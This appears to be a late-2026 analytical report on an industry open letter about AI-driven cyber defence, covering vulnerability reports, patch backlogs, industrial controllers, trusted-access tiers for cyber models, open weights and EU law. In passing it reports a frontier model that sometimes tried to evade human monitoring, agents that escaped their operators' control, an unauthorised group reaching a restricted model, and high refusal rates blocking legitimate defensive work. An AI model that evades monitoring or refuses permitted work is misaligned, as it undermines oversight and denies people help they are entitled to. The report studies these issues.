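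Daniel Stenberg's curl project shows how much work this can involve. In early November, Stenberg said curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck describes as published, curl had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, about three-quarters of those it had decided on. It had rated six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were valid, because that figure covers only findings the outside firms had checked, but it suggests that their checking is very useful. Projects less heavily audited than curl may have more real flaws left to find.

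Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. KIberblick quotes the project as citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Maintainers no longer have to handle minor reports in confidence, but anyone can now read about a medium-severity flaw before there is a fix.

eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* says that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down much earlier in the project, and that a serious bug takes about two weeks to fix on average. If the two-week figure is right, most of the time goes on deciding which reports deserve a fix rather than on writing one.

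KIberblick's publishers run a small AI scanning project, and its results support this explanation. They reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainer could reproduce, and say that 80% now have fixes. These figures are their own, and 120 reports are much easier to check than 38,000. But maintainers evidently can respond quickly to a modest number of well-checked reports.

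Anthropic's ledger also leaves out flaws that its partners find and fix in their own products, where paid engineers do the work. Anthropic said in an early update that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

### From patch to installation

Microsoft is the largest example of a company keeping up with flaws in its own software. It released fixes for nearly 1,000 flaws in September 2026, more than 1,400 on 13 October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*) and 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). The October release alone exceeded Microsoft's previous record for a whole year, 1,261 in 2020. These three months account for about two-thirds of the roughly 5,100 fixes Microsoft had released in 2026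 by then. A year earlier, it was averaging around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of the flaws and helping to fix them.

So Microsoft can write patches at more than ten times its old rate, but its customers still have to install them. Windows fixes arrive bundled into a monthly update, which spares customers 1,400 separate installations, but a company with unusual or old software has to test that update before trusting it. Security experts told Krebs that the huge releases were putting extra strain on corporate security teams.

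Ordinary companies were slow to patch flaws even before this. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, which found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws. The data came from the security-ratings company Bitsight in February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Companies may have sped up since, or the large number of patches may have slowed them down.

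A company that also took 87 days to apply Microsoft's patches would have finished September's release in early December, with about 2,500 fixes from October and November still to install. This example only illustrates the workload, since many companies update Windows faster.

Attackers are much quicker than defenders. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports Rapid7's finding that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives another result from the same research in its title. Both figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploit. Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, so companies would have this problem even if no attacker used AI.

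A repair time of 87 days would fit within the five-month lag between frontier and open-weight models, but that lag helps only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Once a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and customers have days instead of months to install it. Microsoft's October release therefore protected customers who installed it promptly but gave attackers more than 1,400 clues to use against those who didn't. Faster patching by software makers can make slow customers less safe in the short run, although leaving the flaws in place would have been worse in the long run, as attackers' own models improve.

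The usual answer is to install the important patches first. In a Microsoft analysis, *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that attackers concentrate on a small group of serious flaws. They advise defenders to rank flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the affected system is, and how much damage an intruder could do from there. Ranking them this way should make the work far more manageable, since Microsoft knew of only one flaw under attack in its October release and one in November's. But customers have to choose before they know what attackers will do. OpenAI also warns that agents can now combine weaknesses into complex attacks, which would make it riskier to leave minor flaws for later.

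Racing to patch the flaws AI has uncovered can cause glitches of its own, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. In November 2026, a series of outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The report says the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were connected or the work of criminals.

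This is weak evidence that AI-driven patching caused them. An earlier version of the article by Grantham-Philips and colleagues says Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, which may not have been a security fix. Still, any change to a working system can break it. OpenAI reports having to withdraw 0.53% of its own fixes. At that rate, about seven of the fixes Microsoft sent to customers around the world in October would have been faulty. OpenAI can roll back a bad change on its own servers, but a hospital that installs a faulty fix may have to wait for someone else to correct it.

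### Pumps that can't stop

John Gallagher of Viakoo complained that patches for equipment such as door controls are scheduled too rarely, and he calls repair in operational technology "glacial". Viakoo sells tools for repairing such devices, as its article *Volume and Velocity of OT Attacks Now Makes Remediation Urgent* shows, so it benefits from the complaint, but there are good reasons to believe him.

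Installing a patch usually means restarting the controller, and a pump may have to stop while that happens. The security team has to agree a time with the people who run the plant, who may also need to arrange a backup supply or bring in a specialist from the manufacturer. A controller that has run for fifteen years may not start again, and a replacement may be hard to find. The operator has to weigh a definite interruption, and some chance of losing the controller, against an attack that may never come. Waiting for the next planned stop is often sensible for any single flaw, but unpatched flaws accumulate as a result.

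Responsibility for fixing control systems is also divided. DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024) compares these systems to commercial ships, which the manufacturer no longer owns or operates once they leave port. The support a buyer gets depends on the component, the contract and the situation. OpenAI could assign the invented billing flaw to one of its own teams, but a water utility may need one company to write the patch, another to approve it for use with the rest of the system and a local contractor to install it.

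Gallagher doesn't give a figure for "glacial", and Poireault gives no separate median for industrial equipment. The 87 and 107 days are therefore best treated as figures for organisations in general, and plants like these are probably among the slower ones.

Encouragingly, some repairs at a utility don't require a shutdown. The water-system teams that used OpenAI's models kept the water running while they made their fixes. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* doesn't specify whether they patched the controllers themselves or other software, such as the web pages that staff use to reach them. The other software would be much easier to restart.

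### Protecting what nobody can patch

The best reply to Gallagher is to use compensating controls, such as taking a controller off the internet until the next planned shutdown. Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, made a similar case to the US Congress in July 2025. According to the SANS Institute's *Defense is Doable*, he argued that industrial defence needs focus, visibility and a few basic controls rather than specialised tools or huge budgets.

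Such controls would have worked better than a patch against many of the break-ins so far. A guest's introduction on the podcast The GIST of Govt IT described criminals who log in to controllers that are exposed to the internet and still have their default passwords. Criminals don't need a frontier model to find a default password, and no patch fixes one, but changing it takes only minutes.

Operators can also act quickly when frightened. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of Danfoss controllers exposed to the internet in France had fallen by 71% after a cyberattack. That is a far larger improvement than patching usually achieves, but it came after the damage and left more than a quarter of the controllers exposed.

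These controls have limits. Utilities often connect pump controllers to the internet so that one engineer can look after several sites from home. A utility that removes the connection may need to pay someone to drive out at night, and it will face pressure to restore it. A contractor who fits a new modem can also undo the protection without telling anyone, so the utility has to keep checking that it is still in place, just as it would with a patch.

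Disconnection also does little against an intruder who is already inside. CSO Online (2026) describes a group that Dragos calls Voltzite, which other researchers have linked to China. The group had been tampering with engineers' workstations at American energy and pipeline companies to learn what conditions would trigger a shutdown. An intruder like that can reach an unpatched controller from the company's own network. Dragos says fewer than one in ten industrial networks have monitoring that would detect this kind of activity. Dragos sells such monitoring, which gives it a reason to understate the share, but even if the true share were several times higher, most plants that rely on compensating controls would be unable to tell that an intruder had got past them.

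## Who should get the most capable cyber models?

The letter calls on AI companies to provide "responsible model access" and on governments to speed up trusted-access programmes, but it doesn't specify who should qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer the public their best models with cyber safeguards on, and give vetted defenders versions that refuse less. The evidence supports broad access for ordinary defensive work and much narrower access for writing exploits. Defenders also have good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, since a company can refuse or withdraw access when they need it.

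### The same request from two people

Suppose someone pastes the code of the water utility's login page into a chatbot and asks for a request that gets past the password check. A tester hired by the utility needs that request to prove that the flaw is real and later that the patch works, while a criminal needs it to reach the pumps. Both may type the same words, and the code doesn't show the model whether the utility gave permission.

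AI companies try to stop criminals from misusing their models in two ways. They train the model to refuse some requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which set out its first scheme in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that these measures might get in the way of developers and security professionals. Six months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. Anthropic also acknowledged, in *Redeploying Fable 5*, that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5, its general-use model, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

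A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. If vetting cuts malicious requests to 10 in 100,000, the company can switch the classifier off for vetted users. For every 100,000 requests, that lets through 10 malicious ones and stops blocking about 5,000 legitimate ones.

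### How Daybreak works

An independent researcher who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid ChatGPT plan. As of November 2026, the researcher must also register two secure sign-in methods, including at least one physical security key, because an approved account would be valuable to attackers. OpenAI then checks the researcher's identity. It may still refuse the application, since it also weighs the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. A company applies through an administrator and may have to describe its security team and planned work.

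Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI enforces this through legal attestations and monitoring, so it verifies who the tester is but mostly takes the tester's word that the utility has given permission. Even after approval, requests get the standard safeguards unless an administrator has turned Daybreak on for the particular staff or project.

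At the end of November, OpenAI's help page described these tiers:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies, governments | Organisations only |
| Intended work | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attacks, exploit writing, vulnerability research |
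| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | With separate approval |

Red access allows far more offensive work than Blue, which barely differs from standard access. When it launched the two tiers in August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Out of 200 such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete three with standard access and four with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, would complete 190. Blue removes the classifiers, but the model itself still refuses such requests.

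Red expands what users are permitted to do more than it improves the model's skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol scored higher on ExploitBench under the normal limits. Sol also did better on OpenAI's internal test of finding and reporting flaws, a result OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model's shorter reports. A utility's contractor who wants to find and repair flaws therefore loses fairly little by staying on Blue, while someone hired to test a system by attacking it, or a researcher who has to prove that a disputed flaw is dangerous, loses a lot.

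Blue is weakest at giving users access to the newest models. Three months after OpenAI began giving a small group GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, most Blue users still had the model only with standard safeguards, although OpenAI said it was working on widening access. In the meantime, they could use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. But if open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, a three-month wait uses up a large part of the head start that trusted access is supposed to give.

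Monitoring continues after approval. OpenAI's April action plan described a second, after-the-fact check that compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers. If the risk rises, the company can tighten blocking, reduce quotas, move a user down a tier or remove access.

By 3 September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, with "thousands of defenders" among them. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) promised Blue to every verified government body in the United States, from federal agencies to tribal governments, at half the commercial price. These bodies can also request Red at full price. The December total is probably well above 2,000.

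### Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April with a far shorter list. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic declined to name them. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need strong and precise safeguards, and that no developer Anthropic knew of had built them.

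Anthropic then split the product in two. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, gave the public a model of the same class but blocked dual-use cyber work, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable passed some of the risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Because Fable blocks dual-use work for everyone, Anthropic doesn't have to distinguish security testers from criminals among its users, but testers who want to do that work have to apply for Mythos.

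In August Anthropic tried a more inventive approach, giving customers results from Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from letting people steer the model directly, and much less from showing them particular results. A customer can point Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, at its own code and get back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Security companies can build Mythos into their products in the same way.

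Getting help through an intermediary may be the best arrangement available to a water utility. In its action plan, OpenAI concedes that many small utilities, hospitals and school districts couldn't run a frontier cyber model themselves, and proposes to reach them through security companies and similar intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced partnerships for this purpose. A utility with one technician needs a tested patch and someone to call, not a model that writes exploits. The arrangement is much less useful to someone investigating a break-in as it happens, who can't know in advance which questions to ask.

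By November, Anthropic had opened direct access further. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites security teams to apply through the Cyber Verification Program. Access costs $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

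The programme also covers cheaper models, which may matter more. Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, behind Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% but ahead of the previous Mythos model at 61.7%. A vetted team using Opus with most restrictions lifted could therefore have more capable help than Mythos users had a few months earlier.

### How long should the list be?

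Supporters of tight vetting can point out that a company can widen access later but can't undo an attack. A short list of approved organisations can also protect many people if it includes the right ones. When the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. Adding a hundredth small consultancy to the list provides much less protection and creates one more place where a criminal might steal an account.

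Outsiders can get access to a model even when the list of approved users is short. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Cyber Restrictions 2026* (2026), which is not a strong source, mentions a report that an unauthorised group got into Mythos despite the restrictions. If that is right, it weakens the case for keeping defenders out, because they lose access while some intruders get in anyway. But it also shows how attractive these models are to people who shouldn't have them, and a longer list gives such people more accounts to target.

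OpenAI argued in April for giving many more defenders access. In its action plan, it rejected both unrestricted release and keeping the models within "a small number of selected organizations". It reasoned that criminals can do harm without the best model, so withholding it from most defenders hurts defenders more than attackers. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

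OpenAI still decides who gets Red, and then which Red customers get GPT-6 Cyber. A security firm whose rival has been approved is at a disadvantage, and a signed contract doesn't guarantee approval. According to AI Law Wiki, Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos as "fear-based marketing" before OpenAI restricted a cyber model of its own. In June, Axios described the two companies as converging on selective access, and later events have supported that description. They now disagree about how many defenders to admit and how fast.

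Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, argues for openness using the example of PowerView. This published tool showed how an intruder could find powerful accounts on a company's Windows network and move between machines. Because it was public, defenders could reproduce its techniques, learn to detect them and test their own controls. Its code later became part of BloodHound, which maps the routes an attacker could take so that defenders can close them.

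Criminals could also read PowerView, and Frank doesn't estimate how much harm that did. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a published technique stays the same and defenders can eventually learn to spot it, whereas a model can produce a new exploit for each new flaw. Frank wants wider access to come with authorisation and safeguards, and doesn't propose giving everyone access. SpecterOps isn't neutral, since it belongs to OpenAI's partner programme and its chief technology officer praised GPT-5.6-Cyber on the model's launch page.

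### The August access losses

On 19 August 2026, eight days before the letter, people who had been using Daybreak Blue for weeks found they had lost access. One of them, who had had access for more than a month and received no warning, started a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Support staff blamed a technical issue and advised applying again. The user did so and was ruled ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, someone described getting a welcome email and losing access a day later.

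OpenAI apologised on its help page for what it called "our error", and wrote that it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. This suggests that the mistake came earlier than the users thought, and that OpenAI had probably approved people whom its rules should have excluded or sent for further checks. That would explain why some of them failed the second time. OpenAI didn't say what the fault was, how many accounts it affected or where their owners lived, so its explanation doesn't show whether researchers in some countries fared worse than others.

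A few forum posts can't show how common the problem was, or whether every poster was a genuine defender. Some of the removals may have been right, but the procedure was poor. In its April plan, OpenAI described removing access where it detected abuse, yet nobody accused these users of any. They couldn't find out why they had lost access, and OpenAI didn't allow retries or appeals at the time. Someone investigating a break-in that week would have lost the tool halfway through.

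Whole groups of users can also lose access. American export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time after its launch, and Anthropic restored it to "a set of US organizations" once the government approved. In its April plan, OpenAI discussed extending trusted access over time to "trusted democratic allies and partners" abroad. A hospital in Brazil or India has reason to wonder when it will get access and whether a change in US policy could end that access.

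### What Hugging Face's case proves

In July, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's commercial models Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", Fortune reported. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so no classifier could stop them from analysing the attacker's commands and no outside company would see those commands.

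Privacy mattered too, because the logs contained the intruder's tools and working credentials, which few companies would want to send to a supplier during an emergency. Trusted access reduces privacy because the provider must monitor use to catch misuse. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is an example. The company is developing a way to monitor requests inside the customer's own systems, and until then it lets some approved customers keep an arrangement under which it stores nothing.

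Hugging Face concluded that organisations should have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident" on their own computers. Smaller organisations may struggle to do this. Under the company's post, one reader asked whether a victim without a server full of expensive chips could do the same, and another replied that four small machines could run GLM-5.2. A small organisation would still have to buy the machines, set them up and know what to ask the model.

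The Hugging Face break-in only partly supports the case for giving everyone open weights. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Enrolling earlier in a trusted-access programme might have solved most of its problem, since Daybreak Blue covers both incident response and malware analysis. But the break-in unfolded over a weekend, and a company can't count on getting an application approved in that time. The break-in is also a poor example of attackers exploiting open weights. Hugging Face suspected a hijacked commercial model or an unrestricted open one, but the intruders were closed models whose maker had switched off the safeguards.

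There are better reasons to favour open weights. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, whether by mistake, as OpenAI did with some Blue accounts, or because of an export rule. A researcher in any country can use it without asking an American company. A defender can adapt it to unusual equipment and keep using the same version for years.

But criminals get all of these advantages too, and can use the models without being monitored. So releasing a new model is a different decision from using one that is already public. Once GLM-5.2 was public, Hugging Face added no danger by running it, and American defenders would gain nothing from being denied it. Publishing a more capable model gives every attacker something new, and defenders have to hope they are quicker to use it. Ordinary companies take so long to install patches that this is a bad bet for models that can write exploits well, unless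 defenders have already had months to work with something similar.

Four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. An American ban wouldn't delete the copies criminals already have. It would mostly affect people who obey the law, including the next company that needs an open model because its commercial one refuses to read an attacker's commands.

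### "No single company should control the future"

The letter that OpenAI published never mentions open weights, but Brockman's essay, published less than two weeks earlier, treats the next open-weight release as the main reason to hurry. Without the essay as context, the letter's line about no single company controlling the future sounds like an argument for open models, the most obvious way to stop a few developers from controlling a technology.

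The two views can both be right. Cheap, capable models everywhere might make the world more dangerous until defenders have repaired the worst flaws, and safer after that. The timing of each release would then matter a great deal, and the signers could have asked developers to give defenders a fixed period with a new model before publishing its parameters. Z.ai had just held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of testing, so the idea was plausible.

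The letter doesn't answer this question, which probably made it easier to sign. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, while Anthropic won't release Mythos to the general public. Both could accept "responsible model access" because each could take the phrase to mean its own policy. The letter recommends "capable, lower-cost models" for routine work, which could include open-weight models, but the signers don't say so.

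The line that no single company should control the future is also easy to satisfy. Two companies, both American, decide who may use the best-known restricted cyber models, and the US government has shown that it can interrupt at least one of them. That helps explain why the signers ask governments as well as AI companies to speed up trusted access. Even if that standard is met, a water utility outside the United States still depends on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington, and the letter offers it no right to an explanation or an appeal.

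## Does the letter bind its signers, and whose interests does it serve?

The letter does not bind its signers. OpenAI's text has no deadline, sum of money or target, and the signers never promise to do anything themselves. They write "we propose", "we think" and "we call on", but never "we will". OpenAI and Anthropic could have turned the advice to frontier AI companies into promises about their own conduct, but it consists of instructions such as providing "significant funding", with no amount. Organisations that join later need OpenAI's approval, but the page lists no conditions for approval and no way to remove a signer that does nothing.

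This vagueness probably helped attract signers. A bank, an AI developer and a security start-up could hardly have agreed on one deadline or budget within a few weeks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) called the list "unusually broad for a document of this kind" and noted that it came without commitments. In the CyberScoop commentary, Smith says signing required nothing of the companies, and that nobody can ever show the initiative has failed because there is nothing to measure.

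### Three measures that buyers could use

Smith thinks customers can provide the enforcement the letter lacks. Every security vendor that signed the letter publicly endorsed its three measures of progress (organisations protected, speed of containment and whether fixes work), so a customer can ask its vendor for figures on each when its contract is up for renewal.

Smith suggests five questions, the first three of which follow the measures in the letter. The fourth is what the promised hands-on help would cost a 200-bed rural hospital and how many such customers have enrolled. The fifth is how much of the vendor's own product AI wrote and who reviews that code.

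Here is how an invented vendor with 4,000 customers might answer on the three measures:

| Measure | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations protected | "We protect 4,000 organisations" | 1,100 customers have the AI tools switched on, 60 of them hospitals or water utilities; the tools add 20% to the price |
| Speed of containment | "We respond in minutes" | Median of 40 minutes and 95th percentile of 19 hours, against 55 minutes and 21 hours last year |
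| Whether fixes work | "We closed 9,000 vulnerabilities" | The vendor retested 6,000 of the 9,000 fixes, and 540 failed the first retest |

The more useful answers are less favourable to the vendor. Just over a quarter of the customers have the protection that the letter describes. One intrusion in twenty lasted more than 19 hours (the 95th percentile), longer than OpenAI's agents needed to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. In the last row, 9% of the retested fixes failed. If the 3,000 fixes that nobody retested failed at the same rate, another 270 flaws that the vendor marked closed would still be open.

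A vendor could still choose definitions that make its results look better. If it measures containment time from the first alert, an intruder who went unnoticed for three weeks and was then removed in ten minutes would be recorded as contained in ten minutes. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody detects, and the two victims that Anthropic reached after its own test incidents had noticed nothing. Buyers would need to ask when timing starts and who checked the numbers.

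Frank proposes that SpecterOps's customers instead count the dangerous paths to their most important assets that they have eliminated. This count has a similar weakness, since a company can close 50 paths in a year while new accounts and permissions open 60. It is also the measure that best suits SpecterOps, whose BloodHound software maps those paths.

Smith exaggerates in claiming that the signers endorsed every idea in all five questions. The letter asks security companies to measure progress, but it doesn't ask them to publish the results or disclose what they charge. A vendor could refuse to answer without contradicting what it signed. Smith's method also works much better for Capital One than for a town water utility, which buys a standard product and has no lawyer to negotiate the renewal.

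The bigger gap is that the three measures apply only to security companies and their technology partners. The signers offer no equivalent measures for frontier AI companies, such as how many utilities have been given access or how long applicants wait. Smith expects letters like this to create a public position that people can be held to 18 months later, which would be February 2028. By then a buyer could compare a security vendor's figures with those from the year before, but would find it much harder to judge whether OpenAI's funding had been "significant".

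### What European law already requires

In Alger (2026), *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense*, Chris Hughes of the security company Noma doubts that appeals can change how businesses behave. He argues that companies will put security ahead of speed and revenue only when markets and regulators give them enough reason to. The European Union tries to do this through the NIS2 directive, which covers organisations that run essential services, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers companies that make connected products.

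| Law | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Manage cyber risk under the supervision of senior managers; report significant incidents | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, first part | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remainder | Design products securely, handle vulnerabilities after sale, assess whether new products comply | 11 December 2027 |

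Suppose the manufacturer of the water utility's pump software sells it in Europe and learns at nine on a Monday morning that attackers are using the flaw in the login page. The manufacturer must send an early warning by nine on Tuesday and a fuller notification by nine on Thursday, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The final report is due within 14 days of a patch or other corrective measure becoming available or, for a severe incident, a month after the 72-hour notification. One online form sends each report to ENISA and to the national response teams in the countries where the product is on sale.

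The letter sets no such timetable. It asks only that companies share threat intelligence, which the manufacturer could do generously without ever disclosing an attack on its own product. The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and it applies to American companies that sell in Europe. Many of the letter's signers make products covered by the Act, so 15 days after the letter appeared, they came under a binding duty to report.

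Only the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence*, wrote that the Act would make much of what the signers wanted mandatory from that day. In *Get Ready* (2026), a guide for clients, the law firm Skadden expects the reporting duties to put more pressure on companies to fix flaws. But the reporting timetable sets no deadline for a patch, and the 14 days start only when one is ready, however long that takes. The duty to handle vulnerabilities takes effect with the rest of the Act in December 2027. Most of those rules apply to new products, so they will do little for a controller that a plant installed 15 years ago.

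NIS2 fills part of that gap because it applies to the operator. A hospital, power company or water supplier must manage the risks in the systems it runs, including old ones. Its senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures, so European law already makes cyber defence the "leadership priority" that the signers ask for. Incident reports are due within 24 hours, 72 hours and one month, much like those under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to a Council of the EU document, NIS2 and a separate law for the financial sector form the framework for securing critical sectors, which is robust to new threats "if implemented effectively".

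NIS2 takes effect through national laws, and Constantin reported in August 2026 that three countries were about two years late in passing theirs. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites a count showing that only 21 of the 27 member states had passed them. The two figures may come from different months. NIS2 also generally leaves out organisations with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover, so the water suppliers with the fewest staff may have no duties under it.

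The letter adds things that neither law provides. Even with a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the threat of a fine, a utility may have nobody who can repair its pump software. The signers want AI companies to give defenders models, money and training. They also want security companies to test their products continuously against frontier models, and everyone to share fixes that work. The letter also addresses countries with no equivalent law.

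### Selling the fire extinguisher

The case against the signers is that companies that helped create a danger are asking the public to pay for protection they sell. SiliconANGLE notes that most of the vendors that signed already sell AI security products. The signers ask governments to fund cyber defence and to speed up trusted-access programmes, the best-known of which are run by OpenAI and Anthropic. In CPO Magazine's *"Limited Window" to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort*, Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, describes the pattern as "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution".

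John Gallagher of Viakoo objected most to the timing. He said a developer that keeps releasing more capable models while warning of disaster within months can look "like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The signers do not ask any laboratory to delay a release. On 3 September, a week after the letter, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and pledged $1 billion in subsidised tools and support for defenders. OpenAI called Astra its most capable model and said the model sometimes tried to evade human monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to present themselves as part of the solution.

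The list of signers provides some evidence of self-interest too. Flyingpenguin's author compared it with the 17 participants that OpenAI had named in its trusted-access programme in April. Nine had signed on the first day and eight had not. Sorting the names by business gives a clearer pattern:

| Early participants in OpenAI's programme | Signed on the first day | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and security companies | 7 | 2 |
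| Banks and investment companies | 2 | 6 |

Most of the sellers signed and most of the buyers didn't, although both groups had been offered the restricted models. The blog goes too far in treating every missing name as a refusal. It also claims that the sellers signed unanimously, but the security company iVerify hadn't signed. The numbers are small, and some banks may have signed later. Still, the letter seems to have appealed more to companies with something to sell. None of the industrial security specialists checked for the blog had signed, including Dragos and Claroty, whose customers include the kind of plants that the signers worry about.

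Gallagher also suspected that the letter was meant to shift liability from AI developers to the organisations about to be attacked. OpenAI did have legal worries. On 4 August, the State attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) told the company that its "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe put their states at imminent risk, and that the attorneys general intended to take "decisive action".

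An open letter can't transfer legal responsibility by itself. It could help a developer argue in court that a victim had fair warning and should have patched, but it would also help the victim show that the developer knew what its models could do. As a legal strategy, the letter seems about as likely to hurt OpenAI as to help it.

Jake Williams of IANS Research makes a better version of this point. Williams thinks the AI companies want to replace "we screwed up" with the idea that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable and nothing can be done. The signers insist that defenders can make the digital world "much more secure", so the charge of fatalism doesn't fit the letter. The charge that the companies are avoiding blame fits well, because several signers had just lost control of their own agents and their letter is mostly about what everyone else should repair.

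### Did OpenAI disband its risk team?

The Next Web's claim that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, its risk-assessment team, in July needs correcting. If the claim were true, OpenAI would have closed the team a month before telling every organisation in the world to take security more seriously.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August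 but kept the original text, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that the team lost its leader and that different senior staff are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether it is still a team. The Next Web acknowledges that such a change can be an improvement, since it puts the people who assess a danger next to those who build the model, while a central team's warnings may go unread. But the assessors then sit among colleagues who want to release the product. OpenAI has said whom the assessors report to, but its statement doesn't make clear who can stop a launch. The episode raises a fair question about OpenAI's safeguards, but it isn't good evidence that the company had abandoned the work.

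### What the signers' interests do and don't prove

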